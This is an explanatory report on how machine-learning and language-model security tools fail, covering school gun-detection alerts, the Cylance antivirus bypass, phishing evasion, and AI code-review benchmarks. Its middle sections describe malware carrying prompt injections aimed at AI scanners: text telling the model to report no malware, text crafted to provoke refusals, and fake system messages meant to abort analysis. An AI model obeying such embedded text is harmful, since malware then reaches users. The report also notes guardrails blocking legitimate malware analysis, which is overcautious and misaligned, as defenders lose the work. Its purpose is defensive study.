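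The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software responds only to objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more errors on images of some groups than of others. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would be a more direct check. Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

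Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. When an alert goes to many people, somebody will probably see it quickly if the gun is real, but a cancellation has to reach all of them before any of them acts. Smith opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Smith said she noticed it only after police told her that they had cleared the school grounds.

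District officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The district's public statements suggest that the procedure was unclear. Its spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and later that administrators should deal directly with the central security office. In its 28 October update, the district said that administrators receive the alerts for awareness only.

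According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police become involved. The office recommended that the district train senior school staff and police twice a year and reconsider how many people receive alerts. It also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators that month.

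Training and a better display would make staff less likely to miss a cancellation, but would not help much if someone still missed one, because the precinct could send officers based on a forwarded picture. Charles County, also in Maryland, avoids part of the problem by sending Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He said his district had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when the software flagged children playing with toy weapons. He may have meant that no alert had led to a mistaken police response. Charles County is also much smaller, so its record is limited evidence that this arrangement would work in Baltimore County.

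### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarises the claims. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert, the police and the school district have declined to comment on the suit.

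Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint as alleging that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". If this means there were no protocols at all, it is wrong, because reviewers followed a procedure and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The students have a stronger case about what happened next, because the procedure relied on every recipient noticing the cancellation and did not stop someone who had missed it from sending the police.

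The Lawyers' Committee's recommendations address this gap more directly than the inspector general's. The committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. If dispatchers had checked the alert's status, the principal's mistake at 7:17 might not have put armed officers in front of the students.

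### What a test on images would have missed

Testers commonly run a detector of this kind on labelled pictures, some of which contain guns, and count the misses and false alarms. If the pictures included distant guns, Nashville could have learned from such a test how well the model recognises a handgun across a large room, but not that the only connected camera in the cafeteria faced the wrong part of it. If Omnilert's account is right, that camera filmed no gun before or during the shooting, so the software was correct not to raise an alert. It then flagged guns when police carried them into view. The software could therefore have scored perfectly in a test on the camera's footage from that day.

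A test in which someone carried a replica gun through the empty cafeteria, arranged with the school and the police, would have exposed the blind spot in minutes. It would also have shown at what distance the alerts stopped, on which the public explanations differ.

An image test of the system at Kenwood would have recorded the bag of Doritos as one false positive among many. A more accurate model might have ignored the bag, but with thousands of alerts reaching the district, another convincing mistake was bound to happen eventually. An image test could not have shown that the cancellation was easy to miss on an enlarged image, that a principal might call the resource officer about an alert meant only for her awareness, or that after school hours her call would go to a precinct that did not know the alert's status.

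Even a live drill could have missed these faults if it had rehearsed only the arrival of a real gunman. People at Kenwood raised the alarm quickly enough but failed to call it off. To find that out beforehand, the district would have had to run a false alert all the way from the camera to the last person who acts on it. Staff would have needed to send the alert in the evening, cancel it two minutes later, and see whether anyone still asked for the police.

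## How did malicious files and emails get past machine-learning filters?

People who write malware and phishing emails (messages that trick readers into giving up passwords or money) expect to meet a filter and work to get past it. As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to fool the software at Antioch or Kenwood. Attackers can also try one version after another with almost no effort or expense. In the best-documented cases, the filter relied heavily on features that an attacker could change without making the attack less effective.

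### The game that Cylance trusted

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could make the antivirus product Cylance PROTECT classify known malware as harmless. The analysis, bypass and blog post together took them about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

Traditional antivirus software compares each file with signatures of known malware. PROTECT relied mainly on a neural network instead. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, explained in its response that a program called a parser first extracts the file's features, or measurable properties. A mathematical model then turns those features into a verdict.

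Ashkenazy and Zini found that the model treated features associated with one online game as strong evidence that a file was safe. Malware given enough of those features received a harmless score but still worked as before. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, suggests that Cylance had trained the product to ignore the game, perhaps because it had caused too many false alarms. If he is right, the fix for those false alarms made it possible to get malware past the product.

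A feature can identify malicious files accurately and still be unreliable, because attackers may be able to change it. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, so its author can't remove that behaviour, but can freely change features that are incidental to the attack. Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates good files from bad ones, including those an attacker could easily change.

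### How often the bypass worked

The researchers reported success with all ten of the leading malware samples for May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85%, and Loeb gave 84%. Cylance told CERT/CC that its internal tests had produced a rate of 50%.

Ten successes out of ten don't show that the method always works, since a method that works 85% of the time would succeed on all ten files about one time in five. The 384-file sample is better evidence because chance alone would move its result by only three or four percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between the researchers' figure and the company's. The two sides must have used different files, different settings or different definitions of success. BlackBerry's public statement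 omits the 50% figure and doesn't describe the files behind it.

The difference between the two rates matters less to a customer than it seems. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort to get past the model at either rate. For example, an attacker with four malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of getting through, would have a 94% chance of getting at least one past the model.

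BlackBerry's main objection was that Skylight had not found a "universal bypass". The method defeated one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. PROTECT also had defences that monitored memory and controlled scripts and external devices. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "universal", and both claims can be true. Skylight seems to have meant that one method worked on nearly any malware, while BlackBerry meant that the method did not defeat the whole product. The published rates measure how often the model misjudged a file, not how often the altered malware would have done damage with every other defence switched on.

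The objection is hard to reconcile with Cylance's marketing, though. Loeb quotes the company as promising that AI could "truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years". Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini picked Cylance because it was a well-known "pure AI" vendor and easy to download, and that they wanted to test the idea of AI as a "silver bullet". They also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain. Their result is therefore strong evidence about one model but much weaker evidence about its competitors. Ashkenazy suspected that two other AI-based products had similar weaknesses, but he presented no tests of them.

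### The repair

Skylight published on 18 July without warning Cylance first. Ashkenazy said that he and Zini did not consider the problem a software vulnerability, and that they later gave the company the technical details it needed. Loeb called the lack of notice "completely irresponsible". CERT/CC treated the problem as a vulnerability and issued a note, but the note has no number from CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

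By 21 July, BlackBerry had changed the scoring that ran on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers within days. The fix had three parts:

- The parser now checks for signs that someone has manipulated a file's features, and keeps manipulated features from affecting the score.
- The model now detects when certain features carry a disproportionate share of the weight.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

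Limiting the influence of any one group of features is probably the most durable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on knowing which group an attacker will use next. Removing features fixes a known weakness, but the developers presumably included them because they helped the model tell good files from bad. Without them, the detection rate could fall or old false alarms could return. BlackBerry published no before-and-after figures for either.

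Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. Ashkenazy had expected a real solution to take longer. He thought Cylance could quickly block the particular trick, but that correcting the underlying bias would require choosing different features, retraining the model and validating it thoroughly. He did not answer SearchSecurity's questions about the fix.

The CERT Coordination Center also doubted that the patch was enough. It expected the patch to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to deceive the model. It based this partly on the fact that researchers had repeatedly deceived neural networks with a similar structure in facial recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. Files are harder to alter than photographs, because a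 careless change can stop a program from running. The centre acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers, but the altered malware in the Skylight attack still worked, which suggests that the limits are loose.

CERT/CC advised buyers to install the patch and add a separate layer of detection, for example on the email server or the network, that could catch files that fool the antivirus model. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with published toolkits for generating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Testing with such toolkits is a sensible minimum, but they contain general methods, and Skylight's discovery depended on a peculiarity of one product. A model could pass every test in a toolkit and still have a flaw of that kind, such as a bias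 towards files that resemble a particular game.

Ashkenazy and Zini also recommended combining AI with older techniques and using AI mainly for unknown threats. They acknowledged that a vendor would then have to maintain several detection systems, and that the product would lose some advantages of pure AI, such as infrequent updates and light use of the computer's resources.

### Proofpoint's visible scores

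Skylight could study Cylance's product directly because anyone could obtain a copy. A company's email filter should be harder to study because it runs on equipment that outsiders don't control. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes a flaw that made Proofpoint Email Protection, a widely sold filter, easier to study. Versions up to September 2019 wrote the filter's scores into email headers, where outsiders could collect them. With enough scores, an attacker could build a copy of the model, study it, and write emails that the real filter would probably rate more favourably.

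A sender normally learns at most whether an email arrived. A score also shows how close the email came to the threshold, so an attacker can learn much more from each message. The product should not have disclosed the scores, though the model itself may have been no worse than its competitors.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how serious the problem was. The scores came from an engine that detects spam, not viruses or other malware, and they were interim values that the product did not use directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a newer engine whose scoring changes in real time and differs for each recipient, which makes it a poor target for copying. Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and NIST's record contains no independent rating.

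The newer engine is Proofpoint's best argument. The company also pointed out that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, but this is less reassuring because new rules may not change the general scoring patterns that a copied model would reveal. Proofpoint recommended settings that keep scores from reaching outsiders, and told customers they could leave the scores out of emails without making the filter less effective. If so, including the scores had made it easier for customers to check the filter's work but had not protected them any better.

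### What real phishers do

Skylight's researchers and those who studied Proofpoint were specialists looking for weaknesses, but criminals may not need to work as hard. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector that was already protecting customers. The gradients in the title, which are common in academic attacks, show how a model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker who can calculate them knows which changes to make.

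The detector compares a web page's appearance with the real sites of well-known brands. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes its two thresholds. A page that closely resembles a brand's site but doesn't belong to the brand scores above the upper threshold, and the detector treats it as phishing. A page that scores below the lower threshold passes as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, and the detector doesn't block them in the meantime, to avoid false alarms.

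In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages fell into the detector's uncertain range. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the phishing pages among them and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They then looked closely at a smaller set and found that the attackers had used simple, decades-old visual tricks. They found no evidence that anyone had calculated gradients, but said they couldn't prove nobody had. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

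The study's design is another reason for that caution. An attacker who could calculate exactly how to lower a page's score would try to push it below the lower threshold, where the detector would pass it as harmless and it would never reach the analysts' queue. The study therefore shows that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but it was unlikely to catch sophisticated ones. The 9,000 pages also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because they exclude pages that the detector confidently passed.

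The phishing pages that the detector missed varied in how well they deceived people. Draganovic and colleagues showed some of the pages from the company's queue to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised the crude ones. The researchers deliberately chose pages of both kinds, so the result doesn't show what share of all misses would deceive a person. But a vendor with limited staff can use it to set priorities, starting with the pages that deceive users as well as evade the detector.

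Attackers' choices also depend on time, effort and money. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer the faster method, yet when the researchers reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Both contest teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on mathematical attacks, so a test attacker limited to such attacks could miss the tricks that criminals actually use.

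Facebook's spam filter, another of the study's cases, is an example of a defence against attacks that take little effort. It has four layers. The upper layers use a mixture of methods to stop attacks that depend on volume, and deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter delays its response so that spammers can't easily tell what gave them away, avoiding Proofpoint's mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, but they give no miss rate to support the claim, and one of them worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta.

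### Old logos and new brands

Detectors that compare pages with known brands can also fail because their reference logos and screenshots are out of date. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested research models of this type on real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave the models the same list of brands, then added newer logos and screenshots to it and repeated the test. The table shows six models' results on 312,355 pages that imitated brands on the list, and the share of 2,500 harmless pages that each model flagged.

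| Model | Detection rate, original list | Detection rate, expanded list | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 74% | 88% | 16% |
| Involution | 81% | 85% | 4% |
| PhishZoo | 77% | 86% | 94% |
| VisualPhishNet | 39% | 41% | 14% |
| EMD | 31% | 31% | 26% |

On average, the models missed 38.6% of the phishing pages with the original list and 33.8% with the expanded one, but results varied widely between models. Phishpedia, which recognises logos, improved by more than 13 points just because the researchers gave it newer pictures. PhishZoo had a high detection rate, but it flagged an even higher share of harmless pages. PhishIntention flagged no harmless pages, partly because it also checks whether a page asks for a password, but it missed a third of the phishing pages.

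When Ji and colleagues added pages imitating brands that were not on the list, Phishpedia's detection rate fell from 88% to 70%. A phisher could benefit from this gap by imitating a less famous company, even without knowing that the detector exists. The researchers recommend updating the lists continually and having models read a page's text as well as compare its pictures. But longer lists take more computing time. These research models were tested alone. A commercial service would normally combine such a model with other checks, so its customers should see fewer misses than the table suggests.

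### Emails that passed every check

Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied the emails that get past a full set of commercial filters. They worked with five companies in and around the travel industry that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. The filters stop 17% of these as spam or malicious. Employees report about 14,000 of the rest each month, and security experts check every report.

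Between January and October 2024, the experts confirmed 5,181 of the reported emails as malicious. That is roughly one in every 96,000 emails delivered, but it is a minimum, because nobody counted the malicious emails that employees didn't notice or report. Confirmed cases fell from an average of 885 a month in the last ten months of 2023 to 518 a month in the study period. Better filters, fewer attacks or less diligent reporting could each explain the drop.

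About half of the malicious emails contained no link or other web content, so a link scanner would have nothing to examine. Many of these were the first step in a fraud. In one example, the sender posed as a partner company's billing department, falsely claimed that a payment was overdue and pressed the recipient to reply urgently. Another 1,551 emails led to working pages with a fake login form, and 73% of those emails led to imitations of the companies' own login pages. Attackers may have tailored these emails to get past the filters, or employees may be better at spotting a fake version of a page they use every day. Boulila and colleagues accept that both could be true.

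The researchers identify low volume as an important cause of the misses. The typical phishing site appeared in only one reported email, which gives little information to a filter that learns from repeated sightings. They also suspect that attackers register web addresses well in advance because filters distrust new ones. An address's age is another feature that attackers can easily change. Early registration can't explain most of these misses, though, since about four in five of the addresses were still new by the standard several security firms use. Some sites also showed harmless content to automated scanners and the fake login form only to people.

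The study found that, of the 1,137 emails that led to imitations of the companies' own login pages, 339 led to a page that loaded its logo or background image from the real company's servers. A company that monitors such requests can find some of these pages early, even when its email filter has missed the message.

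## How do security tools built on language models fail?

Cylance's antivirus model judged a file by its measured features. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can instead read the file's code and explain in plain English what the program does. Security teams now use language models to check software packages for malware and look for flaws in their developers' code. A model that checks for malware has to read text that an attacker wrote, which may include instructions to the model. A model that reviews developers' code has to distinguish between safe and dangerous code that can look almost the same.

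### Instructions and data in one prompt

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), by a researcher at the software security company JFrog, describes how a typical malware scanner built on a language model works. The scanner tells the model to act as a malware analyst and judge whether a file is dangerous, then pastes in the file. The model receives all this as a single run of text and cannot reliably tell where the developer's instructions end and the suspect file begins. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions to the model in the file, which is known as prompt injection.

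Cohen likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's text for a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs without a surname, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can properly fix SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark the file as data or train the model to prioritize their instructions, but David C thinks such measures may never do more than reduce the risk. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and suggests that they may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

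Malware scanning is close to the worst case for prompt injection, because a scanner exists to read files from people who want to defeat it. A company that sorts job applications with a language model, by contrast, may meet only an occasional applicant who hides instructions in a CV. Adding instructions to malware takes the attacker almost no effort, because the malware still works as before. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) notes that some analysts let a model run commands on their computers, so a successful injection could do direct damage as well as let malware through.

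### Four attempts, from Skynet to Gaslight

The earliest of the four public cases dates from June 2025, when an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. The malware, which its author had named Skynet, contained text telling any AI model that read it to drop its task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The company thought the attempt was probably far from working, and the malware looked half finished. Because the test covered only one crude attempt, it can't show how either model would handle a better one.

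In December 2025 the security company Koi reported a similar attempt in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. Its author had included a sentence assuring AI tools that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner looks for such text and flagged the package. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled another tool.

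The package had stayed available because npm had removed none of its versions and vulnerability databases listed only one as malicious. An open-source security project had identified that version in February 2024. The author then published new versions with the same malicious behaviour, which no database flagged. The package had almost 17,000 downloads by the time of Koi's report.

In June 2026, Cohen described a sample of Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that hides in npm packages. To stop the model from giving any verdict, the attacker had added text resembling material that AI models normally refuse to handle. If the model refused, it would not report the malicious code in the same file.

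Cohen gave the file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces (APIs), a coding agent and a local installation. Anthropic's Claude blocked the analysis in every set-up. Google's Gemini chatbot caught the malware, but the Gemini API blocked the response. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the attempted manipulation.

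Cohen attributes the difference to guardrails, safety filters that can block a model's input or output. In the blocked cases, he writes, the model was sometimes well into a correct description of the malware when the filter replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model would not have solved this problem. His tests are good evidence that the added text could prevent an analysis, at least with the settings of the time, but he does not report that any working scanner let the malware through as a result.

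The fourth case also became public in June 2026. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware for Apple computers that SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence. The malware contains 38 fabricated system messages, including false reports of technical failures, intended to make an AI analyst abort, cut short or refuse its work. SentinelLABS examined the file but did not report testing whether the messages worked on any AI tool.

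Some accounts of Gaslight go further than that evidence. The machine-written summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) says the malware causes AI tools to "misinterpret or abort analysis", as if someone had observed this. SentinelLABS found that conventional antivirus engines on VirusTotal were still missing the sample in late June, but text aimed at language models is unlikely to be the reason. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors were detecting a Gaslight sample.

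| Sample | Purpose of the added text | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, June 2025 | Obtain a clean verdict | Failed on both models tested |
| npm package, December 2025 | Obtain a clean verdict | Koi's scanner caught it; effect on other tools unknown |
| Shai-Hulud sample, June 2026 | Cause a refusal | Blocked analysis in some of Cohen's tests; no known case of a working scanner passing it |
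| Gaslight, June 2026 | Make the analysis stop or fail | No published test |

### A refusal must not count as a pass

Whether a refusal lets malware through depends on the software around the model. If a scanner blocks a file only when the model's reply contains a warning, it will pass any file the model refuses to examine, because a refusal contains no warning. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to a person, a conventional scanner, or a sandbox (an isolated computer where analysts can run it safely).

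Refusals can also distort a vendor's figures. Suppose a scanner receives 100 malicious files, and the model refuses to analyze 20 of them and flags 76 of the other 80. The vendor could advertise a detection rate of 95% by counting only the files that the model analyzed. If the scanner passes the 20 refused files, 24 malicious files get through and the real detection rate is 76%. If it holds them for another check, only the four that the model missed get through without one. Once attackers learn how to cause refusals, the model could refuse nearly all 100 files, and a scanner that passes refused files would then detect almost none.

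The same rule should apply to a timeout, a crash, an answer that breaks off halfway and a reply with no clear verdict. Gaslight's messages seem designed to cause such failures. Holding these files creates extra work, since harmless files will sometimes cause refusals and errors too. If one harmless file in a thousand did so, a company that scans a million files a day would have to check about 1,000 of them by other means. Most of these second checks could be automated.

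That second check should not be another language model with the same weakness. Cohen points out that simple rules could have caught the Shai-Hulud sample. For instance, the package was supposed to contain only descriptions of data types, yet it ran a program as soon as somebody installed it. A rule that checks for this mismatch works regardless of the model's output.

David C likewise recommends safeguards outside the model, and cites a principle for designing them: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Whoever wrote a suspect file should have no power to release it from quarantine, so by this principle a model that reads the file should have none either. The model could raise an alarm but not cancel one from another detector. This would limit the damage from both refusals and false clean verdicts, but it would stop companies from using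 the model to dismiss other tools' false alarms, which is one of the main reasons to want it.

Cohen and Koi both treat text aimed at an AI scanner as evidence of malice in itself. Few legitimate programs would need to contain such text, so finding it is a strong reason to raise an alarm. David C warns against relying on lists of known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in many ways, so a file shouldn't be trusted just because a scanner finds no such text.

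### How AWS tested AI code review

A model that reviews a company's own code can misjudge it, even though the code usually has no hostile author. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released the Deception Benchmark, a test of how well models judge the code they review. AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives the results for 12 models from five companies.

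The benchmark has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, and the model must classify each as vulnerable or safe. Only 9,695 samples count towards the score, and about half of those are vulnerable. AWS included the 5,127 unscored samples to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, and it keeps all the answers secret.

In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. For example, a database query that includes a visitor's input may look open to SQL injection but be safe because the code keeps the input separate from the command. The other 2,707 samples include information about where the code runs. The same code may be exploitable on one network and harmless on another whose rules block the attack. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset drawn from open-source projects, had already paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions,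 but researchers used it to test a much earlier generation of models.

Several reviewers checked each label independently, and AWS moved samples with unresolved disagreements out of the scored set. People then reviewed 100 random scored samples and found no wrong labels, which suggests an error rate below about 3%. Mislabelled samples therefore can't explain much of the models' poor performance. But dropping disputed samples may have removed some of the ambiguous cases that make real code review difficult.

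AWS tried two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a classification, and the "proof-of-exploit" prompt asked the model to establish that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The table shows each model's false positive rate and miss rate with each prompt.

| Model | False positives, direct | Misses, direct | False positives, proof of exploit | Misses, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
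| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
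| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

The low miss rates under the direct prompt overstate how well the models distinguish vulnerable samples from safe ones. Mistral Large missed nothing, but it flagged 99% of the safe samples, and a program that flagged every sample would also have missed nothing. Asking for proof of an exploit worked much like raising the threshold for flagging a sample. It cut false positives by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed 7% to 44% of the real vulnerabilities. AWS's minimum standard for production use is a rate below 10% for both kinds of error, and no model met it with either prompt.

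Newer models were not always more accurate. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, accuracy fell from 77.7% for GPT-5.4 to 58.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest of the 12 models. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 79.3%. AWS mentions GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in its announcement but did not publish a result for it.

### Hard samples and single answers

The error rates are high partly because AWS tried each sample on leading models and hardened or discarded the samples they classified easily (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*). Suppose a model judges 95 of 100 ordinary samples correctly, and the testers discard 80 of those 95 as too easy. The model is right about 15 of the remaining 20, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 75%. The benchmark therefore measures how models handle difficult cases, not how often they would be wrong about everyday code.

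This selection could also affect the ranking. If a sample stays in the test because a particular model got it wrong, that model is at a disadvantage against an equally good model that the testers didn't use. Part of Opus 5's lead could come from this if AWS hardened the samples with older models.

A buyer can't assume that the precision figures apply to their own code either. With the direct prompt, between 52% and 71% of the models' alarms were real. Vulnerable code is much rarer in an ordinary project than in the benchmark, which would lower precision, but most safe code in an ordinary project doesn't look dangerous, which would raise it. If one sample in 100 were vulnerable, a model with both error rates at AWS's 10% limit would raise about 11 false alarms for every real one.

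For some samples, whether an alarm is false depends on what the developer wants to know. AWS reports that models did worse on samples that included information about where the code runs, because they flagged the code and ignored the network rule that protected it. These alarms count as errors in the benchmark, but a developer may still want to know about code that only a network rule protects, since somebody could later change the rule.

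AWS also required each model to answer in a single pass, without running the code, using other tools or checking its work. Commercial products often take several steps, but AWS wanted to measure how well the model itself understands code. It doubts that extra steps would solve the problem. A successful attack proves that code is vulnerable, but nothing comparable proves that code is safe, and asking the same model again usually produces the same judgement.

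AWS is probably right about repeated questions, but tools can supply information that the model didn't have. A product that reported only the flaws it had managed to exploit would raise few false alarms, though it would miss any real flaw it failed to exploit. AWS did not test such products, so its results don't show how well they would work. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it has its own AI-based platform for managing vulnerabilities, Continuum. But Amazon's own model, Nova 2 Lite, came in the bottom half of the benchmark for accuracy with the proof-of-exploit prompt.

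### The PHP flaws and other real finds

GPT-5.6 Sol, the least accurate model in AWS's proof-of-exploit test, helped find one of the most serious software flaws of 2026. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. Attackers could have taken control of a vulnerable web server without a password, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*.

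Accounts differ slightly on who found the flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement from the day of the release, says that the security firm Calif identified one of the two critical flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol and that another firm, Wiz, discovered both independently. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the PHP Foundation credits Calif with finding the flaws in August and describes Wiz as one of the organisations that verified them later.

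The model may have helped show that a known bug could be exploited, rather than noticing suspicious code. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until AI-assisted researchers turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Sabin reports that the flaws had existed for decades. Both could be right if people had known about the bug for two years without realising how dangerous it was. If so, the AI-assisted researchers succeeded at the task AWS's benchmark measures, which is telling an exploitable flaw from one that only looks bad.

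But they had much more than a single pass, and they could check their answer by attacking a server. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) confirms that the people who reported one of the flaws had demonstrated it on a common server set-up. For some other set-ups, they relied on source code analysis and had no complete exploit. A model that raises many false alarms can still be valuable here, because experts can discard the failures and need only one success.

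WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, provides a second example. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites without logging in. The work took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) confirms that the attack combined two vulnerabilities and that WordPress released fixes on 17 July. The $25 does not account for the researchers' skill in directing the model and recognising what it had found.

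When nobody filters the results, software maintainers have to sort through the false alarms. Sabin notes that many earlier AI-written vulnerability reports turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. In Patch the Planet, the OpenAI project through which Calif worked, security engineers review findings first to try to prevent this, according to OpenAI's June launch announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits, a security company and partner in the project, reported hundreds of bugs from the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 software projects. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) also warns of a "firehose" of findings in which maintainers must separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false positives. It doesn't give the number of findings the engineers rejected, so readers can't calculate precision from these figures.

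These successes, like Evolv's counts of weapons found, can't show what share the tools missed. If OpenAI's account of the PHP discovery is complete, even Calif's successful audit found only one of two critical flaws.

*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of about 450 security professionals, published by Cobalt, a company that sells security testing by human experts. In the survey, 78% of respondents said fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities. A respondent whose scanner had missed one critical flaw and caught a hundred could truthfully be among them. The results reflect respondents' opinions and experience, and Cobalt benefits if customers distrust automation. The 9% in the title is the share of organisations that relied entirely on AI automation for testing, down from 29% a year earlier, and is not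 a measure of accuracy.

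## Why do malware detectors get worse after release?

A malware detector can pass a fair test and then miss more threats every month after release, because the model stays as it was when trained while the files it examines keep changing. This is called concept drift. Researchers can measure it in malware because large collections of dated files let them simulate several years of a detector's use.

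### Why the files change

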